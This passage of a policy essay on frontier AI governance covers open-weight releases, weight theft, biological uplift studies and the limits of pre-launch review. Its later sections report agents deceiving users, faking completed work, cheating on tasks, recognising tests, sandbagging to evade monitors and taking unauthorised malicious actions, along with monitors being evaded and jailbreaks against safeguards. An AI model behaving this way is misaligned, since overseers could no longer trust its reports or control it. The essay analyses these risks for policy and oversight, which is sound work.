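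The tests also measured factual knowledge through questions with set answers, which is different from measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, so the researchers had to remove questions that a model could answer by guessing. The attempt to restore the knowledge took only about 17 hours on two chips, far less computing than OpenAI imagined an attacker using.

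A milder form of filtering worked less well for OpenAI. The company roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering matter a lot, and that developers often don't publish enough of them for anyone to compare methods. They also doubt that filtering will work as well for hacking, because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend systems.

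Reviewers can learn quite a lot about a model before its weights are published. They can ask for the results of worst-case training, repeat some of it themselves, and inspect how the developer filtered its data. But they can't rule out a cleverer attack later. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a model far below the danger threshold, but there is a good case for refusing publication of a model just below it and allowing hosted access instead.

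### When someone steals the weights

The risk of theft begins as soon as training has produced weights worth stealing, which may be months before the developer seeks permission to release the model. Requiring that permission could delay the launch for a year without making theft any less likely.

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, in the best-known leak of model weights, someone posted them on an internet forum as a file-sharing download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the models kept circulating. The source appears to have been someone with access to a researcher's copy, and nobody had to break into Meta's computers. A regulator who had approved a release "for researchers only" would in practice have approved something close to an open-weight release.

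Two incidents in October 2026 involved companies with much more capable models, and neither company reported that anyone had taken weights. In the first, a security start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software from outside suppliers. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents never reached source code or model weights, that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were.

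In the second incident, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in one of the company's meeting rooms, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights. The charge is unproven and concerns intercepting conversations, but it is a reminder that an employee could also steal weights.

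These incidents are weak evidence about how well either company protects its weights, since one involved business software and the other a meeting room. But they suggest why a single security inspection would soon go out of date. A company keeps hiring people, changing suppliers and installing new software, and any of these changes can open another way in.

The risk of theft builds up over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief has a 1% chance of stealing a model's weights in any month, and that the model stays valuable for 18 months. The chance of a theft in that period is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. If the developer launches the model after six months, there is a 6% chance that a thief will have taken the weights before the launch review is complete. Supervisors who halved the monthly risk from the start would reduce the overall chance to about 9%.

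Supervisors would need to prevent thefts of weights as well as detect them. If staff discover a theft after a complete copy has left, they can warn the government, but they can't get the copy back. Because the weights are a large file, one useful defence is for the developer to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than 18 days, and staff who notice the transfer within a day can stop it when only about a twentieth of the file has gone. Supervisors could check that such a limit exists and that nobody has quietly raised it, and then hire people to try to get around it.

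The law could also forbid a developer to begin a large training run until it has shown that it can protect the resulting weights. This gate would come much earlier than a release gate, and someone would still have to make sure that the protection lasted. Supervision also adds a small risk, because a thief could bribe or impersonate any official with access to the developer's systems. Officials can avoid most of this risk by inspecting the security arrangements without having access to the weights.

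### If somebody else publishes a similar model

Stopping one release achieves less if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model soon after. The likely delay depends on how far open models are behind the best closed ones.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated how far open models lag behind the best closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step one that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven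 months before it.

AISI regards the longer simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and the estimate doesn't show whether open models will match those as quickly.

The lag also varies with the task. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models on a broad measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the leading US models in a test of building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was significantly worse than the newest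 frontier models at hacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Delaying a model's publication by a few months may prevent a lot of harm or very little, depending on what people do in that time. The table below shows the harm from two hypothetical models over five years. If the regulator refuses publication, another developer publishes a similar model five months later. The first model does 10 units of harm a month, and defenders can do little about it. The second exploits software flaws and does 40 units of harm a month until engineers have repaired most of the flaws, which takes five months. After that, it does 2 units a month.

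| | Harm if published today | Harm if refused | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders can do little | 600 | 550 | 50 |
| Defenders repair the flaws during the delay | 310 | 110 | 200 |
| Defenders wait until the similar model appears | 310 | 300 | 10 |

Refusing the first model prevents only a twelfth of the harm, while refusing the second prevents almost two-thirds, but only if engineers use the five months to make repairs, perhaps using a closed model to find the flaws. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

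The lag also depends partly on the leading developers keeping their best weights private. If one of them published its newest model or had it stolen, the lag would fall to zero that day. Good security and a gate on open releases would help preserve it. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may also shorten the lag. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If that is true, public hosted access to a closed model can speed up its open competitors, and a gate that applied only to open-weight releases wouldn't prevent this.

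### Developers in other countries

Kimi K3 also shows the limits of national law. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their assessment four days before that date, according to Forkast (2026). They had found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot published the weights anyway, TechInformed reports. The two governments had tested a foreign model before its release became irreversible, but neither had direct authority over the company's decision. American supervisors stationed in every American laboratory would have had no more authority over Moonshot than a reviewer at a release gate.

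MacCarthy thinks national law can still do a lot to restrict dangerous open models. Most people download open models from a website such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could reach all of those companies. He accepts that determined users would find copies elsewhere, but says a ban would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary businesses as anything else on the dark web. His argument is stronger for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who wanted to use it would have to rent machines.

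A ban on model copies already in circulation would reduce casual misuse. It would do much less to stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group, and these may be the users most able to cause a catastrophe. Smaller models that run on cheaper equipment will probably also catch up with today's large ones. A ban therefore reduces harm but can't replace a decision about whether to release the weights before they are uploaded.

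A country can also pressure foreign developers by requiring a safety review before they sell in its market, as MacCarthy proposes. This might matter to Moonshot, whose licence requires some businesses that offer Kimi K3 as a service to make a separate agreement with the company. A developer that gives its model away for political reasons would have less to lose. In the longer term, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on a few dangers that threaten both countries, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. He notes that the two governments already work together against online child abuse and fraud, despite their other disputes.

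### The case for openness

Open-weight releases have benefits that are hard to get any other way. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings without depending on the goodwill of the company that made it. For example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Some of AISI's own safety research depends on access to weights.

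Open models also let more people use AI, partly because they are cheap. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed comparison models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Özcan and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence of the wider economic gains. They rely mostly on studies of older open-source software, one of which estimated that such software contributes about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run.

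Publishing weights also has some safety benefits. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mixture of open and closed models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. A small company that can't afford the best closed model might still use an open one to find security holes in its own software. Attackers can use the same model, so this argument is strongest where defenders can act on what they find faster than attackers can.

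Openness also limits the power of a few companies and governments. The ability to switch off a model reassures safety regulators, but it worries some customers. The June order against Anthropic made their concern much easier to see, because customers around the world lost two models overnight through a dispute they had no part in. The government later reversed its ban on Fable 5, but Lawfare describes a loss of trust that will be hard to repair. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open models so that they could "control their fate". Another Lawfare article reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open models as "something you can control".

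Özcan and colleagues accept most of these benefits and propose that developers release models in tiers, basing access on evidence about each model's risks and widening it as that evidence improves. The most dangerous models would stay closed, and harmless ones could be published immediately. They point out that one company can currently decide a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. Just Security also favours judging open models one at a time, because blanket export controls would force developers to check every user's identity, which would destroy most of the value of open access.

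Casper and colleagues also want better methods for releasing models in stages, so that a developer can change its safeguards or decide against publishing the weights before they are out. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 shows why the extra time is useful. During testing, an outside testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it altered another firm's systems. MacCarthy notes that Meta disclosed this only on 5 August, weeks after it released the model to the public as a hosted service. Meta could still restrict the model in August, which it couldn't have done if it had published the weights in July. It now plans to publish the weights of the next version.

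Tiers preserve some benefits of openness better than others. A developer can offer cheap hosted access to a wide public and let outside researchers examine the weights on its own secure machines. But customers who want a model that nobody else can alter or withdraw need their own copy, which the developer of a dangerous model would have to refuse them. The tiers also give whoever sets them a lot of power, which is awkward for people who support openness because they distrust concentrated power. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but some of these people will reasonably still object.

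For the most dangerous models, the objection seems too weak to justify publication, because a developer can still publish later if the refusal was a mistake. It is much stronger for far less dangerous models, where a slow or timid regulator could deprive millions of people of something useful for very little gain in safety. A regulator should probably let developers share weights with selected researchers only if it would be willing to see the model published, since LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them this way.

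## Help with biological and other weapons

Closing accounts, tightening filters or switching off a hosted model affects only future answers. A user who has already learned why an experiment failed will still know it after losing their account, and can tell people who never had one. A group that has finished preparing an attack can carry it out even after the model is switched off.

### From the first question to the attack

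In a hypothetical case, a small group with some scientific training wants to cause an epidemic. It signs up for a hosted model and asks a few general questions, then spends months in a laboratory, asking the model for help whenever something goes wrong. For each stage, the table shows what a release gate, live monitoring and a later shutdown could do.

| Stage | Release gate | Live monitoring | Shutdown at this stage |
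|---|---|---|---|
| The model is ready but not yet public | Keeps the model from the group, or makes filters a condition of release | Has no public users to watch | Has no public access to end |
| First questions | Too late, except through filters it required | Blocks answers, and staff can close the account | Removes nearly all of the help |
| Months of laboratory work | Too late, except through filters it required | Connects questions that look harmless separately | Removes the help still to come |
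| The group has all the help it needs | Too late | Stored records may help the police find the group | Protects only against other users |
| The attack | Too late | Too late | Protects only against other users |

Much of the live monitoring is automatic. Developers use classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A user whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that attackers who had ten tries still got past models' safeguards about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed about 7% of the time. Closing the account after three tries would then reduce the attacker's overall chance to about 19%, at least until the attacker opened another account. So it helps to track users who keep trying, as well as to block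 individual requests.

A later shutdown helps most if the group needs the model repeatedly. If the group got the only answer that mattered in the first week, shutting the model down in the third month does nothing to stop them.

### What a model adds

Uplift is how much a model increases someone's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine provides no uplift. To measure uplift, researchers can give the model an exam, ask volunteers to write a plan with its help, or have volunteers use it while doing laboratory work. Exams cost the least, but they are the weakest evidence of what a person could do with the model.

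The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test from 2025, which asks about practical problems in virus research. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists several statements, and the model or person must pick all the correct ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but couldn't use AI or ask colleagues. The leading model in the original study did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

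Scores have since risen further. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card (a safety document that accompanies a model), compared with an expert average of 22.1%. But the exam has become less useful to reviewers. If every leading model scores more than twice as high as the experts, a reviewer can't use the exam to tell whether any of them could help a beginner do the work.

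In 2025, Anthropic also ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. It also lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift, including Anthropic's test of Claude 3 with 30 experts. Zhang and colleagues warn that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants, so one unusually good or bad plan could change the ratio a lot.

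The 2025 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their safeguards that year, because none of the three companies could rule out that its new models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies did not have to show that a model was dangerous before acting. Under a release gate, doubt about safety is also enough to require precautions, but here each company wrote its own rule and judged its own evidence.

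### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Planning a weapon and making one require different skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with the laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless one. The volunteers worked alone, without a teacher, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

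Only four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish it.

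Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped a little or made no difference, but they probably didn't triple the chance of success.

The trial was too weak to rule out a fairly large effect on the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out important parts of a real project, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than they would be in practice.

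The volunteers may not have used the models as effectively as they could have either. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which may mean that beginners learn hands-on work better by watching someone do it.

People with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so a lot of the help probably came in small pieces over the eight weeks. If real misuse looked like this, a developer could withhold much of the help by cutting a group off halfway through, unless the group could switch to another model.

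Even a modest effect could matter if the harm is catastrophic. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups try to cause an epidemic, each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with the internet alone, and a success would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100,000. If models multiplied each group's chance of success by 1.4, they would add 40,000 expected deaths, and if they multiplied it by 2.62, they would add 162,000. Nobody knows whether a ratio from five separate tasks applies to an entire weapons project, and models might also lead more groups to try.

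### The evidence from 2026

Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices answer questions and complete programming tasks related to biosecurity on a computer, with some tasks lasting as long as 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had completed four of the eight sets of tasks without AI, and novices with models outscored them on three of those four. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices used them badly. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

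The participants knew whether they had a model, which might have affected how hard they tried, and a few found exam questions online. These problems seem too small to explain a fourfold difference. Both this study and the laboratory trial used models from around mid-2025, so the large gap between their results probably comes mostly from the difference in tasks. A review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

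Anthropic has since tested stronger models with people who already have training. In the Mythos Preview test, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan involving a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the plan fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have counted an average below 1.8 as notable. The control group had only six people, and nobody in any group produced a complete plan.

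Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published in June, describes two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophe. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5 can do this, so it treats the model as having reached the threshold. The higher threshold concerns whether a model can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to make new kinds of weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 falls short of this, but called that "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

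The strongest evidence for the higher threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialist ones. Graders thought the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. In a separate test, five teams of three planned a catastrophic attack and reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had at least one critical gap. These samples are very small for such a decision, and Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

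Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision about the next version, Mythos 5.1, and asked the company to work with outsiders on new tests and independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR's reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May, before Mythos 5 came out. In November the developer Reflection compared an early version of its own model with Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, in a study that gave novices five hours to write a plan involving a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was small and its results were not statistically significant, and the company is still running laboratory trials for more capable models.

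Reflection and Anthropic measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview uses the tools available in 2023, while Reflection compares its model with one that is already public, so a model could give a lot of uplift by Anthropic's standard and none by Reflection's.

It is fairly clear that models help both beginners and trained biologists find and combine information and make plans. It is still unknown whether current models make a beginner much more likely to succeed in a laboratory, because the best trial used models that are now well over a year old. Repeating the trial before a launch would also take too long. Hong and colleagues, who ran it, published their results almost six months after the last session, whereas the voluntary American review lasts up to 30 days. To get this kind of evidence in time, testers would have to start on an earlier version of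 the model while its developer is still training it.

### Defenders can repair software

Hacking ability is easier to manage than biological knowledge in one important way, because instructions for exploiting a software flaw become nearly useless once engineers have fixed it and people have installed the update. According to Anthropic, its model Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In April the company gave the model to a limited group, including companies responsible for critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws before most people had anything similar. They had about two months before Anthropic offered a model in the same class to the public.

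Two months of early access would help much less against a new pathogen. Researchers might start work on a vaccine in that time, but they couldn't finish it and vaccinate everybody. Anthropic's policy proposals for biology include checking orders at companies that make DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks, and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures would help against an attacker whichever model the attacker used, but they take much longer to put in place than most software updates. A developer may therefore be able to relax its limits on hacking help as defenders fix their software, while keeping some limits on biology for years.

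Some cyberattacks also do irreversible harm. Hospitals and power companies often run old software that nobody updates, and an attack on them can kill people before engineers restore the system. Once data is stolen, its owner also can't make it secret again.

### Mythos and Fable

A developer can give different people different levels of access to the same model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. According to the launch announcement, both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacked the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic also planned to give a few biology researchers a version that kept the hacking safeguards but removed those for biology and chemistry.

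When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could launch sooner. At launch, Fable switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions included most requests about biology and chemistry.

Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' traffic on models of this class for 30 days. This lets staff look back for misuse that becomes obvious only when someone sees many requests together. Anthropic deletes nearly all the records after 30 days to protect privacy, so an investigation that begins two months later has little to examine.

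Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get around the safeguards on a class of dangerous requests. They didn't find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks that complete protection is probably impossible, and aims to make attacks slow and difficult enough for its staff to notice them before anyone uses them widely.

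Under staged access of this kind, clearing the underlying model would not be enough, because its danger depends on which filters are on and who can have them removed. The filters also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of times biology requests were switched to a weaker model by about 85%. This was probably good for students and doctors, who had been getting worse answers to harmless questions. But a reviewer who cleared Fable in June would have cleared a considerably stricter product, so someone would need to check that the looser filters still blocked dangerous requests.

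Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received an export order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. *The Batch*'s *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

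The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model. It still supported giving government the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

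Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested other models, several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if it is right, the shutdown reduced attackers' hacking ability very little, because they could use other models.

The nationality rule was also badly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic would have lost the tool for studying it.

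*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

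The order withdrew access quickly and almost completely, but it couldn't erase what users had learned between 9 and 12 June. That may not have mattered here, since Anthropic knew of no harmful result from a jailbreak, and engineers can repair the flaws that Fable found. If Fable had instead given someone the missing step for a biological weapon, the order would have come too late.

In return for the lifting of controls on its models, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could look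 for jailbreaks before the models were released to the public.

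## What a review just before launch misses

Government testers who get a model a few weeks before release see it only after its developer has trained it, and often after the developer's staff have used it for months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argued in January 2025 that this is too late for some of the worst dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with cars, toys and medical devices, which mostly endanger the people who use them. A manufacturer can leave crash tests until shortly before a car goes on sale, because an unsold car doesn't endanger the public. But a powerful AI model might harm the public while its developer still has the only copy.

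### Dangers that begin before release

METR describes three of the dangers that a review just before launch misses. A thief could steal the model's weights at any time after training. Employees could misuse the model while nobody outside the company knows it exists. The model could also take unauthorised actions, such as sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside computers or persuading people to help it. It might do this while staff are using it, or even during training.

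Even if reviewers never misjudged a model, a review just before launch couldn't prevent a theft or an employee's misuse that had already happened. Suppose an engineer uses a new model in March to break into a bank, and the review begins in May. The reviewers may correctly conclude that the model is safe to release with its filters on. The harm came from the engineer's access to it, which they had no reason to examine.

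The model's own unauthorised actions are different, because reviewers can test how readily a model deceives people or ignores limits. A perfect review would discover a dangerous tendency, but by May the model might have spent two months writing code inside the company and might already have acted on that tendency.

Refusing a release doesn't end any of these dangers either, since the developer can keep using the model internally. METR points out that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them, even if it never trains the model further.

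METR argued against relying on a launch review alone. It wanted developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test it before most of their staff start using it. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use, published safety policies and protection for whistleblowers. It still called tests before launch "likely a necessary measure" because they can stop criminals from abusing a hosted model or learning from it how to make weapons.

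### What METR found inside four companies

In early 2025 much of this was still a prediction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally a year later. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

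In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they couldn't have made it very robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company made it a priority to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

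When agents had a hard task, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish it, or to look as though they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. The agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of AI agents, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The researcher got past the monitoring with modest effort, though METR thinks current models would find this very hard.

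METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and heard about the other 2 from unnamed companies in the study. In 25 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. The campaign group Secure AI Now gives examples in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app to show that it had finished the job. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a question, then widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look implausibly precise.

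The list doesn't show how often agents misbehave, partly because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests. A better guide is the share of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks that involved cheating, which was 16% according to Secure AI Now. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, possibly because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

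The companies took part voluntarily and could drop out without anyone announcing it. They could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. A compulsory study might therefore have been harsher.

METR couldn't have reached its conclusion by testing the models alone. As 80,000 Hours points out, an agent's opportunity to do harm depends on the security of the company's own systems, which someone testing a single model doesn't see. METR now considers periodic assessments of whole companies much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at its release.

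### Models that recognise a test

A launch review is useful only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it will after launch. Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and others from real use, and asked twelve models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and its score means that, given one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than that developer's older ones.

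Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured the ability to recognise a test at its best. A model with this ability may not use it unprompted. Testers check for this by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from Apollo Research, another testing organisation, which examined GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September. Astra made such remarks in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure rose to 50.6%.

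These rates depend heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how models exploit loopholes in tasks, found an extremely low rate of such remarks. The rates are also lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken signs of recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for open remarks, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026).

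A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a reviewer only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing the chain of thought of o3, an older OpenAI model. When they removed its thoughts about being tested, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The effect may well vary between models, so reviewers would have to measure it for each one, and they can't edit a model's reasoning with an ordinary customer's access.

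Sometimes testers can't reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. If release required a passing assessment, the model would stay unreleased until somebody found a better test, but under a voluntary system the developer can release it anyway.

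Apollo's work on Astra shows how hard it is to interpret a good result. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

That may be slightly too pessimistic for this one task. If Astra recognised half of the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, still roughly a hundredth of Sol's. To hide a true rate of 36%, it would have had to recognise more than 99% of the runs. It mentioned a test in a far smaller share of samples, but it could have recognised tests without mentioning them, so this is hard to rule out.

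In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought a traditional evaluation before release couldn't settle whether they had, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. About ten weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which did misbehave much less. OpenAI had decent evidence that the model was better aligned, including several tests it built after training ended. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. An outside tester with a few days of access can hardly tell real improvement from better concealment.

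A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. AISI, the British testing institute, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions forbade using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, these figures would overstate the danger. AISI didn't know whether this was the case and began further experiments.

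### A few days to look

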